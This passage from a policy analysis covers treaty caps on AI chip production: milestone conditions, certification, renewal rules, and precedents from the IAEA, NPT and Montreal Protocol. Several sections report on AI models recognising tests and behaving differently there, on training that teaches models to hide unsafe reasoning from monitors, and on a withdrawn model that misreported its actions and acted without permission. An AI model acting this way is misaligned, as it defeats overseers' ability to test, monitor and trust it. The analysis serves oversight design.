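One advantage of the rule was that it took pressure off the IAEA. FDD (2019) accused the agency's leaders of hesitating to examine possible violations because the evidence might endanger the deal. This is an opponent's reading of their motives, but the temptation to hesitate would have been much greater under "whichever is later", because the rest of Iran's sanctions relief would have depended on a single IAEA report. Anyone judging whether a chip cap's milestone has been met would face the same pressure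 from a much richer industry.

### Conditions proposed for AI

The best-known condition for lifting a limit on AI comes from a statement launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, to last at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, as saying that it is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

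Scher and colleagues suggest a longer list of conditions for ending the halt in their draft agreement, which includes limits on chips. The four conditions are a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years, established agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues say the details remain open to debate.

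Under both proposals, the restriction continues until someone meets the conditions, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to lift it. Neither specifies who would judge whether the conditions have been met, so the judges in this table are suggestions.

| Condition | What to measure | Possible judge | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus on safety | Researchers' answers to a survey | National science academies | Choose who counts as a researcher; soften the questions |
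| Public buy-in | Polls or referendums | Parliaments | Choose the wording and timing; pay for advertising |
| Years of solved alignment problems | Solutions that outsiders can reproduce | Independent laboratories | Solve many easy problems |
| Agreement that methods work on superintelligence | Predictions tested on successively stronger models | Independent laboratories | Test only models too weak to fail dangerously |
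| Controls on misuse and proliferation | Attempts to defeat safeguards or steal models | Government security agencies | Exclude the best attacks; conceal incidents |
| Monitored joint project | Inspectors' access to it | Treaty inspectors | Keep the best chips and researchers elsewhere |

A treaty could make "consensus" precise by defining it with a survey. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. A treaty might require that share to fall below 5% before the cap ends. The number would be easy to check, but AI companies employ many of the relevant scientists and could change the result by hiring more. A survey also measures researchers' confidence, which may be misplaced.

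Public support is easier to measure than safety, but a treaty would have to specify whose support counts. In an American poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the statement, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll suggests that public support might follow scientific consensus in the United States, but it did not measure opinion in China, whose government would have to agree to the same clause.

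A long record of success can also mislead. The IAEA never cited Iran for a violation in the 29 years before 2003, though Iran had concealed nuclear work for about twenty of them. In 2003, inspectors confirmed that Iran was building an enrichment plant, but other governments, not inspectors, had found it.

Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, when people might be unable to recover from a failure. Their agreement would ban the training runs that could produce such systems, so AI researchers would also have to get most of the evidence for lifting it from weaker ones. The joint project could supply some of the missing evidence by building stronger systems slowly under inspection, but it would need an exception to the halt before anyone had met the other conditions.

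This difficulty is milder for a fab cap. The cap would limit how fast computing power grows without banning any training run, so researchers could keep testing stronger models on existing chips. The milestone could also require less than proof that superintelligence is safe, if meeting it allowed only a limited rise in production.

### What developers could measure in 2026

AI developers have begun to borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case is close to what a milestone clause needs, because it states a claim and the evidence for it so that outsiders can challenge either one.

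OpenAI proposed safety cases in its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Two months earlier, its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability (The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

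By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its processes. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. OpenAI therefore keeps its strongest models in isolated environments and trains them without live internet access. OpenAI knows its models better than any outside judge, so this admission is strong evidence that no developer could honestly claim to have met a demanding alignment milestone in 2026.

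#### Tests that miss failures

In July, OpenAI staff tried a model built for long-running tasks and saw failures that the company's existing evaluations had not caught, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited access. That is a sensible way to improve a product, but it's less reassuring as a way to end a treaty, because whoever judges the milestones would want to know about the failures before the new chips existed.

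Even a good test needs many trials to show that failures are rare. If a model completes n tasks without a serious failure, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, and showing that it is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000.

This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. OpenAI advises developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to stop work if this passes a set threshold. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 ordinary tasks but recognises 90% of test tasks and never fails those. It would fail once in 10,000 test tasks, giving it a 74% chance of passing the 3,000-task test. If it behaved the same way in tests as in ordinary use, its chance would be about 5%.

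Testers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if its reasoning and actions make unsafe behaviour easier to detect, for instance because it writes that it intends to cheat. A developer could easily game a milestone that required harmless-looking reasoning by rewarding the model for it, and so teaching the model to leave out evidence of unsafe behaviour. OpenAI recommends hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model in training. If a treaty relied on chains of thought as evidence, inspectors would need to check that developers had hidden them from the graders.

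#### Results that do not last

Alignment can also get worse from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have succeeded its flagship model less than a month after the flagship's launch. The new model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's account in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

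The tests worked in this case because they detected the decline before release. But a certificate for GPT-6 Astra would have provided little evidence about its successor. The Iran deal had a similar gap. A single IAEA report would have brought Transition Day forward permanently, and the deal's Transition Day provisions included no way to reverse it if the agency could not repeat the finding a year later.

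#### Research by AI systems

Some researchers hope AI systems will do much of the alignment research, which could help reach a milestone sooner. Scher and colleagues describe this as a key aim of the alignment team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They doubt it will work quickly, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. Developers would also need to be confident either that the systems were already aligned or that people could get useful work from unaligned ones.

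A treaty panel would have the same problem. If an AI system produced a proof that people could check line by line, its motives would hardly matter. But if the evidence consisted of thousands of experiments that AI systems had designed, run and interpreted, the panel would have to trust those systems before it could certify similar ones as trustworthy. Automated research may therefore speed up the search for solutions more than their certification.

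### Who certifies

Developers now mostly judge themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes the plans of three developers. Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" that it had identified the risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels, and its board and a trust would review high-risk cases. Google DeepMind relied on internal safety councils, and OpenAI relied on an advisory group that reported to management and a board committee.

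In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI chose that condition and decided when it had met it. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. The evidence may have been good, but outsiders had no agreed standard to judge it by.

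OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a developer can rule against its own product. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI had both safety and sales reasons to shelve the model, so the case doesn't show how it would decide if the two conflicted.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* explains that companies' early safety policies set conditions for halting development when safeguards were inadequate, but let the companies update the policies later. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its condition, dropping its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

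Anthropic made the change openly and had the right to make it. A company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals, and a treaty would remove much of that problem by binding the rivals too. But governments would face similar pressure from countries outside the treaty, and they could also want to weaken a condition they were struggling to meet, so whoever has to meet the milestone should not be able to rewrite it alone.

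Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could develop useful tests, and rivals have some reason to check one another. But all three founders would gain from cheaper and more plentiful chips, so a treaty could use the body's tests without letting it decide when the cap ends.

The IAEA is a better model because its staff work for neither the inspected state nor its suppliers. It also puts the burden of proof on the state. In an IAEA statement, Grossi said the agency will not be able to give assurance that Iran's programme is exclusively peaceful "unless and until" Iran helps to resolve the outstanding questions. But politics influenced the agency's findings too. Hibbs says its former head, Mohamed ElBaradei, resisted calls to report formally on Iran's suspected weapons work, to avoid escalating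 the crisis. His successor, Yukiya Amano, gave the board a summary of the evidence in 2011.

### A cap that never ends, or ends too soon

If nobody ever meets the milestone, the cap becomes permanent. That could happen, because alignment may take decades and no test can prove that a future system will never cause a catastrophe. Governments that want a way out of an uncertain bargain may therefore refuse to sign, as Iran refused to let its final sanctions relief depend on the Broader Conclusion.

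Supporters of a milestone can reply that a restriction should last as long as the danger does. That answers the moral objection, but a practical one remains. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If the milestone can't be reached, the cap could therefore end suddenly when one of the main powers leaves.

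A series of smaller milestones is a better answer. Developers would have to show that current safeguards work well enough for the next increase in computing power, not that every future system will be safe. Each success would let production rise by a set amount, and a failure would stop the next rise without cancelling earlier ones. Governments would get some benefit within a few years, and the tests would stay close to systems that researchers can examine.

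A permanent cap would also restrain AI less each year as algorithms improved, so AI systems might become dangerous before anyone met the milestone, even with the cap still in force.

Conversely, commercial pressure could lead the judges to declare the milestone met too early. Each month of delay would mean fewer sales for chipmakers and less computing power for AI companies, while the harm from a mistake might not appear for years. Governments that wanted tax revenue or a military advantage would share the industry's interest in ending the cap early. Making the judges independent of industry would not remove political pressure, since FDD's complaint about the IAEA concerned an agency with no financial stake in Iran's programme.

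Clear numerical thresholds would help, because a judge who wanted to please a government would have to misreport a result instead of stretching a word like "safe". But they would also encourage developers to train for the test, so the treaty would need secret tests that change every year. The judges would have months to decide whether a milestone had been met, and could keep the cap in place while they were unsure. OpenAI already applies a similar rule to its own monitoring, where staff must pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

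### A sample clause and a disputed finding

The following clause combines these ideas. Its numbers are illustrative.

1. The production limit remains in force until 1 January 2037 or until a certification under this article takes effect, whichever is later.
2. The Panel may certify only if three independent teams have tested the most capable AI models in use and shown, with 95% confidence, that the models take serious unauthorised actions in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Monitors must also detect at least 99% of the violations that testers plant.
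3. The party seeking certification bears the burden of proof. A question that the Panel cannot resolve counts against certification.
4. Nobody may serve on the Panel or a test team who has worked for an AI or chip company, or held its shares, in the past five years.
5. Any party may challenge a certification once, within 60 days, by naming the result it disputes. A new team must repeat that test within twelve months, and the limit stays in force until it reports. Disagreement among the parties does not make a finding invalid.
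6. After certification, the limit rises by 41% a year. It stops rising if a later model fails the tests in paragraph 2.
7. The parties may change these conditions only by amending the treaty, and no change applies to an application already under way.

The last sentence of paragraph 5 comes from Iran's dispute with the IAEA. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. Iran and some other governments argued that these decisions were less legitimate because the board had not acted by consensus. Iran also argued that a three-year delay had weakened the case. The treaty can rule out the first argument, and its deadlines make the second harder to make.

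Suppose the United States applies for certification in January 2038, when the cap is 10 million H100-equivalents a year. Each of three teams gives the models 300,000 tasks. Two teams use specially written tests and find no serious unauthorised actions. The third uses tasks copied from ordinary office work and finds three such actions.

The Panel adds the results together and gets three failures in 900,000 tasks. That puts the failure rate below about one in 116,000 with 95% confidence, so the Panel certifies. China objects that the models may have recognised the first two tests, so only the third team's result should count. On its own, that result shows only that the rate is below about one in 39,000, which is not good enough for certification.

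China's challenge keeps the limit in force while a new team gives the models a million tasks copied from ordinary work. If the team finds four failures, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 109,000, and production can start to rise. If it finds twelve, the models have failed. Seven failures would suggest a true rate of about one in 143,000, but the team could not rule out a rate as high as one in 76,000, so the United States would lose under paragraph 3.

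If China had the burden of proof instead, seven failures would not be enough to stop the certification, because they do not show that the models exceed the limit. Even though both governments accepted the same data, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof.

The challenge would delay the first increase in production by up to a year, which would mean about 4 million fewer H100-equivalents. China might object only to gain time for its own industry, and the limit of one challenge would restrict that tactic but not prevent it. The dispute also reveals a gap in the clause, which doesn't specify whether the Panel may combine results from different tests. The drafters should require each team to pass separately, and every team to include tasks that the models cannot distinguish from ordinary work.

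## Renewing and revising the cap

In the dispute over certification, the limit stayed in force because the clause put the burden of proof on the government that wanted to lift it. A cap without milestones also needs a rule for disagreements. It can lapse unless the parties agree to renew it, or continue unless they agree to end it. This choice determines which government can get its way by withholding agreement, and it may matter more than the number of years in the clause.

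### Who can refuse

Suppose the United States and China have kept to a cap of 10 million H100-equivalents a year since 2027. In 2036 the United States wants to keep the cap and China wants it to end, and neither can outvote the other.

| | Lapses unless both renew it | Continues unless both end it |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the veto | China, by refusing to renew | The United States, by refusing to end it |
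| If the talks fail | The cap ends | The cap continues, unless China withdraws |
| Who has to offer something | The United States | China |

Suppose the cap is worth $10 billion a year to the United States and costs China $4 billion a year. If it lapses by default, China can demand between $4 billion and $10 billion a year to renew it. If it continues by default, China would pay up to $4 billion a year to end it, but the United States would want at least $10 billion, so the cap stays. In theory the cap survives either way, but China gets paid only if the default is for it to lapse.

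In practice, such talks often fail. Each government has a reason to misstate how much it values the cap, and a legislature may refuse to pay a rival. If the talks fail, the default determines whether a cap remains in place.

A deadline makes this worse for the side that wants renewal. China could wait until December 2036 to make an offer and then demand a higher payment, much as Iran could ignore the European offer to extend snapback in 2025. China would also risk losing the payment if it asked for too much. But its chipmakers could spend the year preparing to expand, so China would lose less if the talks failed.

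If the cap continues by default, China could still create a deadline by giving notice that it will withdraw. Whether the United States has to respond depends on what leaving would cost China. If China would gain $4 billion a year from leaving but lose $3 billion to sanctions and reduced trade, it would be $1 billion better off outside, and the United States would have to offer at least that much to keep it in. If leaving would cost $5 billion, the threat to withdraw would not be credible. The protection a continuing default gives therefore depends on the penalties for withdrawal.

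### The vote on the NPT in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) used a different rule, under which no single government had a veto. Its negotiators disagreed in the 1960s about how long it should last, and they settled on a conference 25 years after it entered into force (Selezneva, 2025, *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*). At that conference, the parties would decide by majority whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods" (clause quoted in United Nations, 1995).

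The clause did not list ending the treaty in 1995 as an option. A government that wanted it to end could vote for a short extension or withdraw, but it could not end the treaty by refusing to agree.

Several governments wanted a renewable term. In September 1994, members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, suggested extending the treaty for 25 years, with or without a vote of the parties. According to the Arms Control Association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, a South African legal opinion then added the option of a series of successive periods. A vote at the end of each period would have given countries without nuclear weapons a regular chance to ask whether the nuclear powers were disarming.

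South Africa sought support for a rolling 25-year extension but could not unite the other non-aligned countries behind it, and the United States and its allies pressed South Africa to drop the idea. Canada meanwhile collected signatures for an indefinite extension. By the third week of the conference it had at least 90, more than half the parties, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. A group of non-aligned states still formally proposed the rolling extension, and Mexico made its own proposal.

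Canada's side could have won a vote, but the parties wanted consensus on such an important decision if they could get it, as the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* explains. They didn't even adopt rules of procedure until 10 May, two days before the conference ended, because they were arguing over whether the ballot should be secret. The indefinite extension passed without a vote as part of a package with three other elements:

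- **A stronger review process:** preparatory meetings of ten days in each of the three years before a review conference, which the parties hold every five years.
- **Principles and objectives:** a list of goals, first suggested by South Africa, that included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996.
- **A resolution on the Middle East:** a call for a zone free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states wanted because Israel was outside the NPT.

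The Acronym Institute estimates that without these promises, perhaps a third of the parties would have refused to accept indefinite extension. The promises have a mixed record. The preparatory meetings take place, but the 1996 test-ban treaty has never entered into force, and the Middle East has no such zone.

Governments also disagree about whether the extension depended on the promises. Many argue that it did, because the conference adopted the review process and the principles first. The nuclear powers and their allies prefer to treat the decisions as independent. The countries that had wanted a rolling term could complain at later conferences, but they no longer had an extension to withhold. Anyone who gives up a renewal vote on a fab cap in return for, say, guaranteed access to chips should get the guarantee written into the same clause that gives up the vote.

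Majority rule worked in 1995 partly because the most powerful governments were on the winning side. The United States and China are unlikely to let other countries outvote them on chip production. They might accept majority rule if the majority had to include both of them, but each would then have a veto again.

### Tightening limits under the Montreal Protocol

A treaty can also last indefinitely while its numbers change. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and its parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical through "adjustments". Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. A government proposes a change at least six months before the parties meet, and the parties then try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided it has majorities among both developing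 and industrialised countries. The change binds all parties without ratification, normally six months after formal notice.

The parties soon used this procedure. The original text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed that to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. Adding a new chemical to the list was slower because it required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

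A fab cap could divide its rules in the same way. The parties could lower the permitted number of wafers by adjustment and extend the cap to a new kind of product, such as high-bandwidth memory, by amendment. The double majority could protect both the countries that make chips and those that only buy them.

However, manufacturers found substitutes for CFCs, so each cut cost less than they had feared. AI developers' only substitute for computing power is better algorithms, which would undermine the cap.

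### How MIRI's draft would change

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues continues by default. Article XV makes it "of unlimited duration", like the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it binds each country until that country withdraws.

Article VI of the draft lets the Executive Council, whose members at first are the United States and China, limit annual production, but it doesn't specify whether a limit set for 2028 also applies in 2029. If the Council has to set a new limit each year, the cap would expire every December and either government could end it by refusing to approve a new one, even though the agreement itself has unlimited duration. Adding the sentence "Each limit remains in force until the Council replaces it" would fix this.

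Other parts of the agreement change by different routes. The Coalition Technical Body, the draft's staff of experts and inspectors, handles most technical questions.

| Change | Who makes it | If the Council does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical definitions and inspection methods | The Technical Body | The change stands |
| Urgent changes to training thresholds, the size of monitored chip clusters or restricted research | The Technical Body's Director-General, immediately | The change ends after 30 days |
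| Annual limit on chip production | The Council, by consensus | No new limit |
| Amendments to the articles | The Council, by consensus | No amendment |

Any member of the Council can veto a technical change, but it has to object openly. A government can end an emergency measure just by withholding approval for a month. For example, if a new training method suddenly made small clusters dangerous, the Director-General could lower the size limit the same day, and the old limit would return after 30 days unless both governments agreed to keep the new one. This protects countries from an overzealous official, but it also makes the emergency power weakest when the two governments disagree about the danger.

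The Director-General's emergency power does not cover chip production, which is reasonable because a month's output adds little to the world's stock of chips. The Technical Body could still change the cap's effective level by redefining H100-equivalents. If the new definition gave more weight to memory, a fab making memory-heavy chips would have to produce fewer of them under the same limit.

Under Article XIV, all members would attend a review conference every three years. They could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Amendments would take effect by Council consensus alone, so Brazil or India could be bound by a rule it had never accepted. This is faster than the Montreal procedure, but it gives countries outside the Council little reason to trust that the terms they sign will last.

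#### Leaving the agreement

A country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, wording common in arms treaties, but it would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year, it would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the Council approved, or permanently disable them. Other members could still act against it after it withdrew if it tried to build superintelligence. The draft allows measures up to cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort.

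Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties. The terms would discourage a country from joining to get chip factories and then leaving with them, but they would do much less to keep the United States or China in the agreement. A government that withdrew to build more powerful AI would be unlikely to dismantle its fabs first. Moving the equipment would also require the Council's consensus, and nothing in Article XV removes a Council member that has given notice of withdrawal.

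Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out. American and Chinese officials could install switches that could permanently shut down each other's chip clusters. Or new chips could be designed to stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their approval. If a country left the agreement, the others would stop approving its chips. Governments may hesitate to let a rival switch off computers that run their hospitals and banks.

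They also concede that withdrawal is hard to deter. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had no end date, but the United States withdrew from it in 2019, accusing Russia of violations.

### Three years between reviews

The draft's review interval is shorter than the NPT's five years, but AI changes much faster than nuclear technology. Suppose the Council sets a limit on wafers and doesn't change it until the next conference. By the loosening formula, if computing power per wafer grows by 30% and algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the effective compute produced annually grows by a factor of (1.3 × 3)³, or about 59, in three years.

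The table compares this with what would happen if the draft's ban on research into AI algorithms and chipmaking worked fully or partly. In the partial case, hardware improves by 10% a year and algorithms by 50%, figures chosen only for illustration.

| Progress under the cap | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research ban | 3.9 times | 59 times | 902 times | 6 months |
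| Only chip technology frozen | 3 times | 27 times | 243 times | 7.6 months |
| Ban partly effective | 1.65 times | 4.5 times | 12 times | 17 months |
| Only algorithms frozen | 1.3 times | 2.2 times | 3.7 times | 2.6 years |
| Both frozen | None | None | None | Never |

Without the ban, a review every three years is far too slow. To restore the cap's original strength at the first conference, the Council would have to cut the wafer allowance by 98%, which no chipmaker could plan for. If algorithms alone were frozen, the cut would be about 55%, which is still severe for a single meeting. By the time of that conference, fabs would also have produced a third more computing power than if computing power per wafer had stayed constant.

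The research ban would probably allow some progress. Article VIII covers the design and fabrication of better AI chips as well as better training methods, but it divides restricted research into "prohibited" and "controlled". Controlled research could continue under monitoring, so the cap might loosen even if everyone obeyed the rules.

Chipmakers could also adopt technology that already exists. Scher and colleagues note that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process. By TSMC's figures for density and speed, moving a product from that process to the 2-nanometre one would roughly double the computing power per wafer. The doubling would happen only once, but it could fall entirely between two conferences.

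Scher and colleagues accept that three years between meetings may prove too long. Meeting more often would help only if both governments then agreed to act. Under a consensus rule, the wafer limit stays the same unless both agree to change it, so the government that prefers a looser cap can wait while improving technology makes the limit less restrictive.

An automatic adjustment would reverse this advantage. The treaty could lower the wafer allowance by 23% a year, enough to offset 30% growth in computing power per wafer, unless the Council agreed on another figure. Inspectors would measure the actual growth each year. If it were only 13%, the 23% cut would shrink the total output of computing power by 13% a year, and chipmakers could reasonably ask for a correction. Basing the cut on the latest measurement would avoid most such disputes. This method would be much harder to apply to algorithms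 because estimates of their progress differ widely.

### Yearly licences for Korean-owned fabs in China

The United States already has a yearly renewal system for chip factories. Samsung and SK Hynix, large South Korean memory makers, have plants in China that depend on American equipment. Until the end of 2025, they could import most of it without individual licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, announced the end of this exemption on 29 August 2025 in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It said it intended to license equipment to operate existing plants but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology.

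That December, the US government approved shipments to both companies for 2026, according to sources cited in The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. The companies' permission used to continue by default, but now lapses every year unless the government renews it.

Samsung's plant in Xian and SK Hynix's plant in Dalian make NAND, a type of memory that stores data in stacked layers and keeps it without power. AI data centres use NAND drives, but the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI processor is a different type. The licences are also one government's decision about foreign companies rather than an agreement between equals. They are still useful evidence because officials and chipmakers have had to apply a rule against expansion to real factories.

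#### What counts as expansion

SK Hynix built a cleanroom at its plant in Dalian in 2023 and has left part of it empty. It argues that installing machines there would not be an expansion because the room already exists. TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026), citing a Reuters report, says that the Commerce Department had neither approved nor formally refused the machines by early November. Executives from SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had met Commerce officials nearly ten times since August and rewritten their applications several times.

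Filling an empty room with machines is an expansion by any measure of output. SK Hynix can argue otherwise only if "capacity" means floor space, and the Bureau's statement did not define the word. A fab cap could prevent this dispute by recording how many wafers each plant can process per month on the day the treaty starts.

The rule against upgrades seems looser in practice than on paper. In October 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix confirmed that they were upgrading their Chinese plants in consultation with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. Samsung plans to move its plant in Xian from about 200 layers to 286, and SK Hynix wants to go from 192 layers to at least 240. Kwon (2026) reports in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* that, according to one source, SK Hynix had permission for up to 240 layers. Reuters could not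 establish how much of the necessary equipment the US government had licensed.

Samsung says it is not expanding capacity, which can be true if it measures capacity in wafers. But if each layer holds the same amount of data, the new chips would store about 43% more data per wafer at Xian and 25% more at Dalian. A cap on the number of wafers would similarly loosen as chips improve.

#### Planning a year at a time

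A company plans a factory over many years, so a one-year licence leaves most of the plan uncertain. In early November, SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian plant, with less than two months left on its 2026 licence. Executives at both companies have warned publicly that geopolitical tensions are undermining their Chinese operations, and The Straits Times calls deciding how much to invest there "tricky".

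The restrictions have also contributed to Samsung and SK Hynix losing market share in China. Kwon cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that Samsung's share of China's NAND market fell from 36% in 2025 to 33.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while SK Hynix's fell from 20% to 17%. Over the same period, the share of their Chinese rival YMTC, which does not need these licences, rose from 28% to 38.5%. A fab cap that left out one capable producer would probably shift business to that producer too.

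Uncertainty may even encourage the companies to invest sooner, because a company that may not get a licence next year has a good reason to buy its machines this year. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, reports that both are raising equipment spending at their Chinese plants through 2027 while future access to Western tools becomes less predictable. Demand for memory is high, though, so they might have raised spending anyway.

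Yearly renewal gives the US government a lot of leverage, and other issues have entered the talks. Solidigm plans to spend about $45 billion on two plants in New York and wants to pay for them partly by producing more in Dalian. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington risks putting heavy burdens on the companies whose investment it needs. A yearly vote on a fab cap would invite similar bargaining, and governments might trade chip production against unrelated issues such as tariffs or arms sales.

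Longer licences with a fixed notice period would solve part of the problem. If a licence ran for three years and continued unless the government gave eighteen months' notice, companies could plan maintenance and hiring, and the government could still end the licence.

### Objections to an indefinite cap

#### Entrenchment

An indefinite cap could preserve the advantages of whoever is ahead when it starts. MIRI's draft would indefinitely bar India from importing equipment for an AI chip fab without the consent of both the United States and China. The Council can admit new members only if its existing members agree. The NPT, which has 191 parties, also divides its members into unequal groups, but the weaker members had a vote on extending it, and they won promises because that vote was coming. A fab cap could give all its members a vote on how production is shared out, while the Council decides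 the total.

Critics also worry that governments could use permanent monitoring of chips and researchers to control their own citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that parts of their plan could be abused this way, but answer that an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument for an agreement, but not for an indefinite one, since a renewable agreement would prevent the same race for as long as governments kept renewing it. Requiring each country's legislature to renew the surveillance powers separately would address the worry about abuse more directly.

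#### Lost benefits

Capping chip production would make computing more expensive for medicine and science as well as for dangerous projects. If researchers solved the safety problems in year eight, an indefinite cap might continue for years afterward because one government profited from the shortage. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up some benefits of AI, but they reply that people could keep using existing systems and that the Technical Body could exempt safe applications such as medical technology.

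They also argue that nobody knows how long alignment will take. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that an agreement without an end date lets leaders choose a long halt or stop early. But stopping early would need consensus, just as extending a fixed term would, so an indefinite cap could last too long and a fixed term could end too soon.

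Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the danger. Suppose each extra year of the cap costs 1% of the world's yearly output, and a catastrophe would cost a hundred years of output. Another year is then worth its cost if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 10,000. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% will find that easy to believe, as long as the cap still restrains anyone. If the cap has loosened 59-fold since the last review, another year may cost money but do very little to lower the risk.

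#### Refusing to sign

Governments may not join an agreement they can't foresee leaving. Koremenos's finding that most economic agreements have fixed terms supports this worry. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was concerned enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with joint declarations and information sharing, then moving to binding limits as trust grows. They expect the ban on selling chips to non-members to attract other countries. That incentive would work on countries that import chips, but not on the United States and China, which would make the rules.

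The right to withdraw also makes an indefinite cap less permanent than it sounds. But the harder it is to leave, the less the right will reassure a hesitant government. MIRI's withdrawal terms, which require a country to give up its fabs, would probably deter some governments that a simple notice period would satisfy.

The NPT's negotiators compromised on 25 years and left the permanent decision to people who would know how the treaty had worked. A fab cap could run for ten years, after which a conference could extend it indefinitely or for further fixed terms. If the conference could not agree, the cap would continue for another five years. Governments would know from the start that their only way out was to withdraw, and some would still refuse to sign. Others that would reject a permanent cap at the outset might accept ten years with a vote at the end.
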